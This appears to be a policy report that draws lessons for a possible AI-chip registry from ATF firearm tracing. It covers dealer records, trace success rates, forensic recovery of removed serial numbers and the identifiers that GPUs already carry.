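Every licensee must keep an acquisition and disposition (A&D) book. When a gun arrives, the licensee records its maker, model, serial number, type and calibre, the date, and the supplier. When the gun leaves, the licensee adds the date and the recipient's name, with an address for a private buyer or a licence number for a business. A sale to a private buyer also requires a Firearms Transaction Record (Form 4473), which includes details of the buyer's identity document and background check. ATF uses the book to find the sale and the form to identify the buyer.

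Both records depend on shop staff writing things down correctly, and staff often fail to. ATF's *Fact Sheet* for fiscal year 2025, which ended that September, lists 8,472 compliance inspections among 127,739 licensees. Inspectors found no violations in 4,604 of those inspections. In the rest, the most common violation was an inaccurate, incomplete or late entry in the A&D book, with 40,763 instances. Inspectors also found 23,415 failures to obtain a completed Form 4473. A single careless shop can add hundreds of violations to these totals, so they do not show what share of all entries is wrong.

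Dealers must also tell ATF when someone buys two or more handguns within five business days. ATF keeps the buyer's name for two years, or longer if a trace links the gun to a criminal investigation. If police recover one of these guns in that time, ATF can identify the buyer without contacting anyone. ATF used multiple-sale reports to complete 7.2 per cent of trace requests in 2021, up from 2.5 per cent in 2000.

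The largest collection comes from dealers that have gone out of business. A dealer that closes without a successor must send its records to ATF within 30 days, and ATF scans them. By June 2025, ATF held about 1.3 billion images and was receiving about 6.8 million more records a month. Staff cannot search the images by a buyer's name or with text-recognition software. Scanning has fallen behind at times, and about 47 million pages were still unscanned at the end of 2021.

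Tracing would be much less successful without these files. ATF used them to complete 45.6 per cent of all trace requests in 2022 and 46.4 per cent in 2023. The share peaked at 63.5 per cent in 2007. These percentages count failed requests in the total, so closed dealers' files account for an even larger share of successful traces. Any registry that relies on companies' own records, including one for chips, would need someone to take over the records of resellers that go out of business.

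### How long should the records last?

In *Firearm Records Retention Periods* (May 2026), ATF proposed to destroy records from dealers that have closed 20 or 30 years after receiving them, instead of keeping them indefinitely. Dealers still in business would be allowed to destroy their own records 20 or 30 years after a sale. They had a similar right from 1985 until 2022, but ATF has always kept the records it received.

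ATF argues that old records are becoming less useful. In fiscal 2015, a quarter of successful traces relied on a record more than 20 years old, but by fiscal 2024 only 11 per cent did. The share fell mainly because police were asking for many more traces of newer guns. The number of traces that needed an old record fell much less, from 55,036 to 49,920, and it was about 51,000 in fiscal 2025. (One table in the proposal gives 24,885 for 2025, but that is the figure for the first half of fiscal 2026.)

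Parsons (2026), in *ATF Proposal Would Make Older Crime Guns Untraceable*, makes the same objection and warns that the change could hinder roughly 50,000 traces a year. She writes for a website of Everytown, a group that campaigns for stricter gun laws. Her figure matches ATF's count, but it probably overstates the immediate loss because it is based on the age of the sale, whereas ATF would count from the day it received the file. If a shop sold a rifle in 1995 and closed in 2015, a 20-year limit would leave the record on file until 2035.

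Nearly all of the proposal's risk to tracing comes from ATF destroying its own files. In 2024, files from dealers that had gone out of business supplied 48,319 of the old records that ATF used, almost all of them. Under the earlier 20-year rule for working dealers, ATF closed only about 0.3 per cent of traces because a dealer had destroyed an old record. The proposal could therefore ease the burden on shops with little harm to tracing if ATF kept its own archive. But much of the political pressure is about that archive, which some gun owners fear could become a national register.

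### How often does ATF find the buyer?

For guns recovered in the United States and its territories, ATF identified a buyer in about three-quarters of traces in 2017 and four-fifths in 2023.

| Year | Trace requests | Traced to a buyer | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2017 | 337,903 | 252,345 | 74.7% |
| 2018 | 354,195 | 269,363 | 76.0% |
| 2019 | 365,937 | 278,313 | 76.1% |
| 2020 | 404,518 | 317,339 | 78.4% |
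| 2021 | 460,024 | 365,501 | 79.5% |
| 2022 | 521,559 | 413,618 | 79.3% |
| 2023 | 515,121 | 411,207 | 79.8% |

ATF has since published data for 2024 and 2025. The crime analyst Jeff Asher (2026) calculates in *How New ATF Firearms Trace Data Helps Tell A Story* that the share rose above 80 per cent for the first time in 2025. The number of traces fell slightly for the second year running.

Other official figures look inconsistent with these because they measure something else. ATF has also reported "completing" 84.3 per cent of requests in 2021, but it counts a trace as complete once it has confirmed the manufacturer or importer, even if it never finds a buyer. In an October leaflet, ATF (2026) gives a success rate of roughly 75 per cent. Its totals for all requests imply similar rates, with 464,325 buyers identified from 614,995 requests in fiscal 2024 (75.5 per cent) and 477,401 from 654,879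 in fiscal 2025 (73 per cent).

The totals for all requests include duplicates and guns that foreign police recovered, which are harder to trace. Only 36 per cent of the guns recovered in Mexico in 2022 and 2023 led to a US buyer, according to *Foreword by ATF Director Dettelbach*. For guns that American police recover at home, a better estimate of the success rate is four in five. The rate also varies widely by state. Between 2017 and 2021, ATF found the buyer for 84.8 per cent of guns from Wisconsin but only 61.9 per cent of those from California.

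Most of the long-term improvement has come from better requests and from fewer requests about old guns. ATF reports that invalid or incomplete descriptions fell from 14.4 per cent of requests in 2000 to 8.5 per cent in 2021, which it credits to police training and the automatic checks in eTrace. Guns from before the 1968 Act fell from 11.6 to 3.2 per cent of requests. The share of requests sent through eTrace rose from 27 per cent in 2004 to 91 per cent in 2021. Over the same period, the centre's staff fell from 418 to 356, but traces per employee rose from 620 a year to about 1,540.

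### Why do the other traces fail?

ATF failed to find a buyer for 439,716 of the 1,922,577 guns that American police submitted between 2017 and 2021. It recorded these reasons:

| Reason | Traces | Share of all requests | Share of failures |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Incomplete or invalid information from police | 137,765 | 7.2% | 31% |
| Dealer's A&D record missing | 95,395 | 5.0% | 22% |
| Gun made before 1968 or too old to trace | 65,945 | 3.4% | 15% |
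| Serial number partial, incomplete or obliterated | 48,601 | 2.5% | 11% |
| Gun traced to a government body, police force or the military | 25,904 | 1.3% | 6% |
| Other | 66,106 | 3.4% | 15% |

Bad information from police stopped almost three times as many traces as damaged or incomplete serial numbers did, and missing dealer records stopped about twice as many. Even a serial number that no one could remove would not have prevented most of these failures. In a few cases counted as failures, ATF did find where the gun went, but the recipient was a police force or an army unit rather than a retail buyer.

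The table may still understate the importance of damaged numbers. Some of the errors in the first row may come from officers misreading worn or shallow marks, and police may not bother to submit guns with no readable number.

Of these problems, technology could most easily reduce the first row for chips. A computer can read a digital identifier and send it to a registry without anyone copying it by hand, which would prevent most transcription errors, though not errors in the registry itself. Missing sales records, the second row, would be as much of a problem for chips as for guns.

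### What does tracing achieve?

ATF's leaflet defending the tracing centre describes five investigations. After a gunman killed seven people at a parade in Highland Park, Illinois, in July 2022, ATF traced a gun left at the scene to Robert Crimo III, who was not yet a suspect. Police arrested him within hours. After a shooting killed eleven people near Los Angeles in January 2023, police recovered a gun that California's own system had no record of. ATF traced it to the suspect, and police found his car the next day.

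In both cases the killer had bought the gun himself, which made the trace unusually useful. A trace can also help when it does not immediately identify the gunman, as it did after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in Butler, Pennsylvania, in July 2024. ATF traced the rifle to its original buyer in Bethel Park. While agents were on their way to interview the buyer, colleagues sent them further intelligence that allowed them to identify Thomas Crooks as the gunman.

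These cases are good evidence that a trace can give police a name within hours when they have no other lead. But they are not typical, since about 1 per cent of trace requests between 2017 and 2021 were urgent. Asher finds that nearly 10 per cent of traced guns come from violent crimes and 7 per cent from drug offences. The most common categories are guns under investigation, illegal possession, other weapon offences and found guns.

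ATF also says in the leaflet that traces are critical to solving thousands of crimes a year, but it does not explain how it arrived at that number. A count of leads cannot show how many cases were solved because of tracing, since police would have solved some of them anyway. Comparing cities that request many traces with cities that request few would not be enough either. Cities with more gun crime recover more guns to trace, which could make tracing look as if it caused crime. A convincing study would have to compare places where tracing changed for some reason unrelated to crime with similar places where it did not change.

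### Using traces to find traffickers

Investigators can also combine thousands of traces to look for trafficking, the movement of guns into the illegal market. Their main measure is "time-to-crime", the time between a gun's last known sale by a dealer and its recovery by police. ATF treats a time-to-crime of less than three years as a possible sign of trafficking. In 2023 the median was 2.9 years, and 49 per cent of traced guns had a time-to-crime of less than three years.

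Traces can also show the routes along which guns are trafficked. Dettelbach describes three within the United States, along the east coast, along the Mississippi River and in the south-west. ATF linked 12 per cent of traced guns on the east coast route and 13 per cent on the Mississippi route to at least one shooting, compared with about 6 per cent nationally. A study by Weigend Vargas and Goldstick, described in The Smoking Gun's *California's Crime Gun Report Points to Glock and Turner's Outdoorsman*, mapped routes using guns with a short time-to-crime and identified Arizona to California as the largest in North America. Findings like these can help police decide where to look, but they do not measure how much trafficking police prevented as a result.

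Time-to-crime is also easy to over-interpret. Investigators can reasonably use it to choose cases, but it doesn't reliably show how many guns were trafficked. Everytown's *The Supply Side of Violence* uses it to estimate that more than 930,000 guns sold between 2017 and 2023 were probably trafficked. Everytown considers this an underestimate because it leaves out guns that police never recovered or traced. But a gun can have a short time-to-crime without having been trafficked, because the original buyer may still have it or a thief may have taken it. The interval also falls when many people buy new guns, as they did in 2020. The median dropped from 4.2 years in 2017 to 2.1 years in 2021, and Asher attributes much of the change in those years to the buying boom.

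### Do traces change how dealers behave?

A dealer whose guns often turn up at crime scenes may be careless or corrupt, or may sell a lot of guns in a city with a lot of crime. *Firearms Tracing* (2024), published by the gun industry's trade association, NSSF, quotes a 1998 ATF statement that a trace in no way suggests that the dealer or first buyer committed a crime. To judge a dealer fairly, ATF would need to compare the dealer's traces with the dealer's sales and then examine the sales themselves.

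Such an examination can expose a suspicious pattern of sales, as in one case described by Everytown. Over five visits between April and July 2022, one man bought about 23 nearly identical Glock pistols from Renegade Firearms in Greenville, Mississippi. He belonged to a group that moved more than 60 guns to the Chicago area, where police recovered some soon after purchase. Courts convicted all six members, but the shop faced no penalty, and records will not deter a dealer who expects no consequences.

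Everytown credits ATF with shutting down hundreds of bad dealers in recent years through stricter enforcement and better use of information about crime guns, and notes that gun violence fell sharply at the same time. The timing is weak evidence that the closures caused the fall. ATF repealed the stricter inspection policy in April 2025, yet Asher described crime as still falling rapidly in October 2026. Other causes were clearly at work, and neither trend can be used to measure the effect of tracing.

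### Traced guns are not a random sample

ATF's warning about its trace data applies to all of these uses. Its *National Firearms Commerce and Trafficking Assessment (NFCTA)* (2023) says that police do not trace every gun used in crime and that not every traced gun was used in one. The guns they submit "do not constitute a random sample", so the data cannot show which models criminals prefer or where they usually get their guns. ATF makes a partial exception for places where police trace guns comprehensively, because it considers the data from those places representative of the guns that offenders use there.

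Trace requests from American police rose by 36 per cent between 2017 and 2021, but a police force that starts submitting every gun it recovers will send more requests even if crime stays the same. Chip inspectors would face the same problem if they checked only shipments that looked suspicious. They could catch smugglers that way, but they would also need to check some shipments at random to estimate how many chips had gone missing overall.

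## How are firearm numbers removed, and how often are they recovered?

People who want to hide a gun's history usually file, grind or scratch its serial number until it is unreadable. Forensic laboratories can often still recover the number, because stamping characters into steel also changes the metal beneath them.

### How common is removal?

Estimates of the share of crime guns with obliterated serial numbers range from under 3 per cent to 20 per cent. Before the 2001 marking rule, the Johns Hopkins centre gave ATF the high figures of 15 per cent for guns Baltimore police recovered in 1998 and 9 to 20 per cent nationally. The low figure comes from ATF, which attributed the failure of 2.5 per cent of traces between 2017 and 2021 to a partial, incomplete or obliterated number.

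The gap exists partly because the figures measure different things. Baltimore's police counted defaced guns among all the crime guns they recovered, while ATF counted failed traces among the guns that police chose to submit. ATF's 2.5 per cent therefore excludes guns whose buyers it found after a laboratory restored the number, as well as guns that police never submitted because they had no number to enter. But it can include guns whose numbers are incomplete because of wear or rust rather than tampering.

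The difference is still large. If 9 to 20 per cent of the 1.92 million guns in ATF's data had obliterated numbers, that would be 173,000 to 385,000 guns, but ATF recorded only 48,601 failures of this kind. The older figures are also weak evidence about the whole country, because the passage ATF quoted does not name who made the national estimate, and Baltimore may not be typical. Between 2017 and 2021, ATF found the buyer for only 60 per cent of the guns from Baltimore, one of the lowest rates among large cities.

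Trafficking investigations produce an even lower figure. ATF's *Type and Volume of Firearms Trafficked* uses agents' descriptions of the kinds of guns involved in 8,055 investigations that closed between 2017 and 2021. Guns with obliterated numbers appeared in 119 of them, or 1.5 per cent, compared with 1,514 for stolen guns. This is a count of cases, so a case with one defaced pistol counts the same as a case with two hundred. It probably also understates the problem, because investigators sometimes discover a trafficker by tracing a recovered gun, and they cannot trace a gun with no readable number.

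It is therefore unclear whether removal has become rarer since the 1990s. To find out, a police force would have to count defaced guns the same way in both periods, before any laboratory work and including guns it did not send to ATF.

### Why a removed number can survive

When a press drives a hard stamp into steel, it squeezes and bends the small crystals that make up the metal below. Some of this distortion disappears when the stamp lifts, but the rest is permanent and reaches deeper than the characters. An examiner can still recover the number after the characters are removed, as long as some of the permanently distorted layer remains, according to the Forensic Technology Center of Excellence's *Validation and Evaluation of Magneto-Optical Imaging Technology for Recovering Obliterated Serial Numbers* (2015), a study for the US Justice Department's research institute.

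Acid dissolves deformed steel at a different rate from the steel around it. Deformed steel also disturbs a magnetic field and reflects a beam of electrons in a less orderly pattern. Each recovery method uses one of these differences to locate the deformed metal, which has the same outline as the missing characters.

Two scientists at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory, checked how deep the deformation goes. White and Keller, in *Restoration of Firearm Serial Numbers with Electron Backscatter Diffraction (EBSD)*, describe hammering a letter X into polished stainless steel and then examining a slice through the mark. They detected deformation about 520 micrometres, or half a millimetre, below the bottom of the imprint. The imprint was 140 to 170 micrometres deep, so the hidden evidence went three or four times deeper than the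 visible mark. (They put the total depth at 760 micrometres, which is more than these figures add up to.)

That X was about twice as deep as ATF's minimum of .003 inches (76 micrometres). A number that only just meets the minimum may leave a thinner deformed layer, so ATF's choice of depth, made to suit manufacturers' machines, may also affect what a laboratory can recover later.

Recovery also depends on how the manufacturer applied the number. In dot peening, a vibrating stylus punches each character as rows of small dots, which deforms the metal much as stamping does. A laser vaporises the metal without pressing on it and leaves only a thin zone altered by heat. Mechanical engraving cuts metal away. Plastic has no layer of deformed crystals, so a laboratory has nothing to recover. ATF requires a steel plate in plastic frames, which gives the laboratory some metal to work on, but Small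 Arms Survey's *The Method behind the Mark* warned in 2010 that a person could remove such a plate without critically damaging the gun.

Manufacturers have been moving towards laser marking even though it leaves less to recover. In 2010 an entry-level laser machine cost $41,000 to $48,000, and a stamping machine cost $5,500 to $6,800. But the laser marked a 20-character code in about four seconds and worked on both metal and plastic. It also didn't touch the gun, so it could mark a finished weapon without bending any part of it. At high volumes, laser marking cost a dollar or less per gun. A 2005 United Nations agreement, the International Tracing Instrument, asks states to ensure that marks are recoverable "as far as technically possible", but ATF's rule has no equivalent provision.

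### Acid etching

Most forensic laboratories use acid to recover removed numbers. The examiner polishes the damaged area and applies an etching solution, usually a version of Fry's reagent. The Louisiana State Police explain that the acid works faster on the compressed metal under the old characters, so a faint image of the number appears. *The Potential Application of EBSD to Serial Number Restoration* describes an example from Los Alamos National Laboratory, where Necker and Forsyth ground the digits 193 off a stamped number, polished the surface, and used Fry's reagent to bring up a "ghost" of the original.

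Etching needs little equipment, but the reagent is toxic and corrosive and takes skill to use, according to *Potential application of liquid dye penetrants for serial number restoration on firearms*, which proposes dyes as a possible alternative. Acid also eats into the surface, so each attempt destroys some of the evidence. Etching fails if the damage has gone below the deformed layer, or has disturbed that layer so much that the old pattern no longer stands out from the new one.

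Chemists are still improving the technique. In 2025, *Modulating Reaction Kinetics Using an Electrolytic Method* reported recovering vehicle identification numbers from a common structural steel in three to four minutes, more than five times faster than conventional methods. The researchers ran a low-voltage current through dilute hydrochloric acid and added a compound that forms a protective film on the metal. The deformed areas then corroded faster than the metal around them, which sharpened the contrast. The method could work on firearms, but the researchers have not yet adapted it to corrosion-resistant alloys.

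A laboratory must also be able to defend its procedure in court. OSAC (2023), an American organisation that drafts forensic standards, proposed a standard test method for restoring obliterated numbers. The method lets each laboratory choose the appropriate steps under its own policy.

### Magnetic methods

Magnetic particle inspection leaves the gun's metal almost intact. The examiner polishes the area, places the gun on a magnet, and sprays it with a liquid containing fine black magnetic particles. The deformed metal distorts the magnetic field, and the particles gather where the field is distorted, tracing the characters. If nothing appears, the examiner can magnetise the gun and spray it again. An attempt takes minutes, and if it fails, the examiner can still use acid.

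A magneto-optical sensor shows the same magnetic differences without the spray. It is a thin, transparent film with a mirrored underside, which the examiner lays directly on the metal. Polarised light, whose waves all vibrate in one direction, passes through the film and reflects back off the mirror. The metal's magnetic field rotates the direction of vibration slightly, by amounts that vary across the surface, and a filter turns these rotations into light and dark areas that a camera can photograph. Germany's federal police had been using a single piece of film in casework since 2009, according to the Forensic Technology Center of Excellence.

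Both techniques work only on metal that responds to magnets, which rules out aluminium and zinc alloys as well as plastic. The sensor must also lie flat against the surface, so a rough or deeply scratched area needs polishing first, and a curved barrel needs a smaller piece of film.

### Electron microscopes and heat

Electron backscatter diffraction (EBSD) examines the metal's crystals directly. A scanning electron microscope moves a beam across the polished surface, and the electrons that bounce back from each point form a pattern, which is blurrier where the crystals are deformed. Software scores the pattern's sharpness at each point and draws a map on which the missing character appears as a region of low scores.

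In 2010, Necker and Forsyth used electron backscatter diffraction (EBSD) to map a 9 they had ground off mild steel, and the digit was clearly visible on several of the maps. At NIST, White and Keller polished away an X until nothing showed on the surface. An ordinary electron image showed only a faint outline, but the EBSD map showed the letter plainly. Ost (2015) reports in *Crystal pattern mapping can recover obliterated serial numbers in metals* that the team thought such an image would probably be acceptable as forensic evidence.

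The main practical obstacle was time. NIST's equipment needed nine hours for one letter, or three full days for an eight-character number. White and Keller found that they could discard 99 per cent of the points in their scan and still recognise the X, so a coarser scan might take about five minutes a character and under an hour for the whole number. They estimated this from the existing data and did not run the faster scan. Necker and Forsyth did run a coarse scan of the 9, and it took about five minutes, which makes the estimate more believable.

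These experiments show that the method works in principle, but under conditions far from those of casework. NIST tested one letter of known shape, which its own staff had stamped deeply and removed carefully. White and Keller wrote in *Firearm Serial Number Restoration with Electron Backscatter Diffraction* that it was still unclear whether EBSD could work at greater depths than acid etching, and left that comparison for later research. They also had not yet tested EBSD on real guns with carelessly defaced numbers or on laser-engraved numbers.

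Thermal imaging is at a similar stage. In Idaho State University's *ISU researchers develop way to recover defaced serial numbers from stolen items*, the chemist John Kalivas said his team's process, which combines heat images with statistical analysis, had worked on many test samples and one real sample.

### How often do laboratories succeed?

Laboratories recover 50 to 80 per cent of stamped numbers, by the usual estimates. Small Arms Survey puts the chance of recovery at about 50 per cent for marks in metal. Necker and Forsyth give a typical success rate of 60 to 80 per cent for recovering stamped numbers by etching, and much lower rates for engraved or laser-etched ones, but they offer no data to support the range.

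The best controlled evidence is the 2015 study by the Forensic Technology Center of Excellence. A sheriff's laboratory in Johnson County, Kansas, removed the serial numbers from 67 steel guns in its reference collection. Two of its examiners, each with more than ten years' experience, then tried to recover the numbers, first with the magneto-optical sensor and then with magnetic particles. The table gives the results for the 61 guns that the study sorted by marking method.

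| Marking method | Guns | Sensor: full number | Sensor: part | Particles: full number | Particles: part |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Stamping | 20 | 45% | 15% | 40% | 20% |
| Dot peening | 21 | 62% | 5% | 71% | 5% |
| Laser etching | 20 | 35% | 15% | 35% | 10% |

(The study prints 75 per cent for full recovery of dot-peened numbers with magnetic particles, but that row then adds up to 104 per cent. Its other totals imply 15 guns out of 21, or 71 per cent.)

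The sensor recovered the full number from 29 of the 61 guns and part of it from another 7. Magnetic particles did about as well, with 30 full and 7 partial recoveries. The removal tool made little difference to the sensor, which recovered all or part of 56 per cent of the filed numbers and 61 per cent of the ground ones. The sensor recovered nothing from six other guns, where the damage had disturbed the deformed layer itself.

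The examiners recovered all or part of ten out of twenty laser-etched numbers, which contradicts Small Arms Survey's earlier listing of laser marks as unrecoverable. Laser marking seems to make recovery harder, but each group had only about twenty guns, so the evidence for ranking the marking methods is weak. Counting partial recoveries, the sensor recovered only two more stamped numbers than laser-etched ones.

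Real cases are probably harder than this test. The laboratory stopped removing metal once a number was no longer legible, while a criminal may keep going. It had also written down each number beforehand, and an examiner who has already seen a number may find its faint characters easier to recognise. All the guns were made of steel that suits magnetic methods, but many modern pistols have plastic or aluminium frames. However, the examiners did not use acid, which might have recovered some numbers that the magnetic methods did not.

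The type of steel also affects how much metal can be removed before a number is lost. In related tests on steel bars, examiners looked for six stamped characters after technicians had removed successively more metal. After shallow removal, all six were visible in every type of steel. At the depth where the last character vanished from a common alloy steel, five of the six were still detectable in both carbon steel and stainless steel. The study's absolute depths are unreliable because it gives the deepest detection as both 0.040 inch and 0.10 millimetres, which differ by a factor of ten. Where the sensor could still detect something, the examiners recovered only 50 per cent of characters in the alloy steel, 62 per cent in carbon steel and 81 per cent in stainless steel.

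At these rates, successful restoration cannot fully explain the low share of failed traces in ATF's data. Suppose that 9 per cent of crime guns still had obliterated numbers, the bottom of the older national range, and that police sent every one to a laboratory that fully restored half. About 4.5 per cent of traces would still fail for this reason, nearly twice the actual share. The other causes are probably guns that police never submitted for tracing, misread numbers that ATF recorded as invalid information, and perhaps a real difference in how often people remove numbers.

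### Misread characters

A restored number can also be wrong, and some characters are harder to read than others. In the Johnson County tests, the examiners could make out every 7 within the sensor's range but only half of the 1s. Of the characters they could make out, they correctly identified every 8 but only a third of the 5s. Near the limit of detection, they twice read a K as an X, and once each confused a 3 with an S, a 6 with a 9, a 2 with an 8 and an 8 with a 5. Agreement between examiners on the earlier steel samples was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.44 on a scale where 0 means no agreement beyond chance and 1 means complete agreement.

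Misreading a digit can be worse than failing to recover it. If an examiner reports a 5 as an 8, the result may be the valid number of another gun, and ATF could trace it to someone unconnected to the case. Checking the maker, model and calibre offers some protection, because they often won't match the wrong gun's record. This check helps less when the maker has sold long runs of one model with consecutive numbers.

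The Forensic Technology Center of Excellence also tried sharpening images of partly recovered numbers in Adobe Photoshop, and reported full numbers in its examples. In one case, the examiners had been unsure whether a stamped number had seven or eight characters until they studied the negative images. But the researchers developed the procedure on an image whose correct characters they already knew, and adjusted the procedure until the unclear characters became readable. In a convincing test, examiners who had never seen the original numbers would use the finished procedure.

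### What a partial number is worth

If a laboratory can read a pistol's serial number only as 48?17?2, the two missing digits leave 10 × 10 = 100 possible numbers. Each additional unreadable digit multiplies that total by 10, and each unreadable letter multiplies it by up to 26. But examiners can often rule out most possibilities for a blurred character. If the first missing digit must be a 3 or an 8, and the second a 5 or a 6, only four possible numbers remain.

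The maker's name, model and calibre are usually still visible on the gun, so the manufacturer can narrow the list further by checking which of the 100 numbers it gave to that model. Suppose 40 fit, and sales records show that 6 of those went to shops in the state where police found the gun. Detectives then have six buyers to look into, one of whom may have reported a theft or may know the suspect. The other 34 numbers remain possible, since guns cross state lines.

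The position of the missing digits also matters. If the last two are missing, the candidates are 100 consecutive numbers. Those guns are probably the same model from the same period, so knowing the model rules out few of them, but the maker may have shipped many of them to the same wholesaler. If the first two are missing, the candidates are spread across the maker's whole production, and knowing the model and approximate age may rule out nearly all of them.

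Examiners have reference works to help them read unclear characters. The State of Maine's restoration procedure lists an ATF guide to the structure of serial numbers and a searchable database for firearm examiners among its references. If a manufacturer always begins a model's numbers with three letters, for example, a blurred third character that could be a B or an 8 must be a B.

Tracing every candidate is possible but laborious. At the pace of ATF's tracing centre in 2021, 100 separate traces would take one person roughly three weeks. Police might consider that worthwhile in a murder case, but not for an abandoned pistol.

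A partial number is often more useful when police already have a suspect. If the suspect bought a pistol of the right model and its recorded number fits all five readable digits, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. If serial numbers were random, the chance of a coincidental match would be one in 100,000. The chance is higher in practice because serial numbers run in sequence, so many guns of the same model have the same leading digits. The match would still be strong evidence.

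### Hidden numbers and microstamping

Manufacturers can also prepare for removal by marking a gun more than once. The International Tracing Instrument encourages states to have the main marking repeated on parts such as the barrel, slide or cylinder where that suits the weapon. Having extra copies helped the police in the St. Hilaire case, where one of the three copies was illegible.

A visible copy of the serial number is as easy to remove as the original, so some manufacturers hide a second number. The Nebraska State Patrol tells investigators that certain manufacturers put hidden serial or tracking numbers on their products and cross-reference them to the visible ones. Its crime laboratory can find the hidden number and, if necessary, ask the manufacturer for the matching serial number. This works only while the location stays secret and the manufacturer keeps the cross-reference. A buyer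 who swaps parts between guns can also defeat this method, or accidentally mislead investigators, because the hidden number may be on a part from another gun.

Ost reports that the NIST researchers suggested placing serial numbers below the surface if laboratories adopted EBSD widely. Criminals could not see the numbers, but laboratories could read them with a microscope, so the method would not depend on secrecy alone. The idea follows from the experiment, since a polished-over X is in effect a hidden mark. But a police officer could not check such a number at the roadside, and someone who removed enough metal would destroy it even without knowing it was there.

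A maker of AI chips could use the same kind of redundancy by putting a second identifier in another component and recording which two belong together. If an inspector later found a pair that did not match the record, that would be evidence of a swap or a forgery, even if both identifiers were individually valid. However, an honest repair could produce the same mismatch unless the repairer updated the record, a problem gun investigators already face with exchanged barrels.

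Microstamping marks cartridge cases as well as the gun. The maker engraves a tiny code on a part inside the gun, typically the tip of the firing pin, which presses the code into the case when the gun fires. Police who find only an empty case could then identify the gun, whereas restoring a frame number requires having the gun itself. The code has to survive repeated firing and print legibly on a small, curved piece of metal. An owner can also replace the firing pin, and a revolver keeps its empty cases until someone removes them, so police may find none at the scene.

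*Emerging Technologies Affecting Small Arms and Light Weapons Controls* (2026), from IANSA, an international network that campaigns against gun violence, lists microstamping among recent innovations relevant to marking and tracing guns. The list also includes laser engraving, which gun manufacturers were already using in 1999, so inclusion is little evidence of microstamping's reliability. To measure how well it works, researchers would need to fire large numbers of rounds from many kinds of gun and count how many cartridge cases an examiner could read without knowing the code beforehand.

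## What identifiers do AI chips already carry?

Federal law requires one serial number on a gun, and anyone can read it in good light. A server with eight AI chips has dozens of identifiers, which several companies write at different stages of production. The table lists the main ones, from the outside in. Nvidia's and AMD's AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs). A die is a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer.

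| Identifier | Who writes it, and when | How to read it | Power needed? | What it identifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box label | Shipper, at dispatch | By eye or scanner | No | A shipment |
| Server serial number | Server builder, at assembly | Label or software | Only for software | A chassis |
| Board serial number | Board's maker, at assembly | Sticker or software | Only for software | A circuit board |
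| Software ID, such as a UUID | Chip's maker, before sale | Driver software | Yes | A GPU |
| Electronic chip ID (ECID) | Foundry, when testing the wafer | Test pins | Yes | A die |
| Device key | Chip's maker, during manufacture | Indirectly, from the chip's signatures | Yes | A GPU |

### Labels and serial numbers

A customs officer can check the labels on a box and on the server inside it without turning the server on. But neither label identifies the chips, which someone can replace.

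Nvidia also puts a serial number on each GPU. According to Nvidia's (2023) guide for customers, the number is on a sticker with a bar code, usually near the bracket that fixes the card to the server. The guide's examples are 13-digit numbers such as 1560220011008. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors visit data centres and check these numbers on a random sample of chips. The GPUs are inside the servers, so inspectors may have to interrupt a customer's work to see the stickers.

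Software can often read the same number without anyone opening the server. The program nvidia-smi, which works with Nvidia's driver, can do this while the operating system is running. The server's baseboard management controller, a small separate computer for remote administration, may also be able to read it. Dell, HPE and Lenovo controllers have web pages that list GPU serial numbers, so an auditor could collect the numbers for a whole data centre remotely. But Nvidia warns that some servers have no such controller and that some controllers cannot list the numbers.

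Strictly, the serial number belongs to the board, not the chip. Nvidia's nvidia-smi manual defines it as the number printed on each board and warns that several GPUs on one board may share it. In Nvidia's larger systems, the GPU modules also plug into a shared baseboard. The 2023 guide shows separate electronic records for the baseboard and a module, yet both sample records contain the serial number 0321719078904. That number is probably a placeholder, but a registry that stored only serial numbers would still not show whether an entry meant one GPU or a board that holds eight.

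### Numbers that software reads

Each Nvidia GPU also has a universally unique identifier (UUID), which the nvidia-smi manual describes as globally unique and immutable. The UUID does not appear on any label. A second number, the Per Device Identifier, is 64 bits long, which allows about 18 billion billion values.

Other numbers on the same screen do not identify a particular GPU. The part number gives the model, and the bus address gives a position in the machine. The index gives the order in which the computer found the GPUs, which can change after a restart. AMD's tool also uses both kinds of number. Users can select a GPU by its UUID, but AMD explains that the "oam_id" field is the physical slot. If a technician swaps two GPUs, each keeps its UUID but takes the other's slot number.

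Nvidia's software can also divide one GPU into several smaller ones for different users, so an auditor who counts the devices the software lists may count more GPUs than the building contains. On some systems, nvidia-smi reports the serial number of the chassis and the GPU's slot within it. A registry that recorded both could link each GPU to its server and show when a GPU had moved.

Technicians already use board serial numbers for repairs. Dell's *PowerEdge* support article on finding a failed GPU says the UUID can identify the part but the serial number is easier to search for. A registry that ignored board serial numbers would therefore be inconvenient for the people who maintain it.

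An auditor who relies on any of these numbers has to trust the computer that displays them. That is fine for routine maintenance, since the owner has no reason to lie to its own technicians, but a smuggler could edit the list of numbers before sending it to an inspector.

### The number in the silicon

The electronic chip ID (ECID) is a number that the factory writes permanently into a die. It typically records the production lot, the wafer and the die's position on the wafer, such as lot 4127, wafer 13, column 5, row 9. No two dies can come from the same position on the same wafer, so each number is unique and chip makers, unlike gun makers, don't have to check for duplicates.

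An engineering standard from 2013 defines the ECID, but the evidence that AI chips have one is indirect. *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, a blog post by nacicankaya, argues that TSMC must be able to identify its dies to track manufacturing faults. Despite its title, the post says only that TSMC has such identifiers "in all likelihood", and it cites no document from TSMC or Nvidia that confirms this. The inference is strong, because a factory that could not trace a faulty die to its wafer would struggle to fix its process. But a regulator would need the companies to confirm what the number contains and how to read it.

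The factory writes the ECID in one-time programmable fuses while the die is still part of the wafer. Each fuse is a microscopic link that stores one bit. An intact link can stand for 0 and a blown link for 1. The test equipment writes a 1 by sending enough current through the link to change it permanently.

A bit can therefore change from 0 to 1 but never back. Someone with electrical access could turn 1010 into 1011, 1110 or 1111, but not into 0110, because that would require repairing the first fuse. A forger can spoil an ECID but can rarely change it into another specific ECID, a protection that a gun's serial number lacks. A maker could also make spoiled numbers obvious by using only numbers with a fixed count of 1s. If every valid four-bit number has exactly two 1s, blowing another fuse leaves at least three, making the number invalid.

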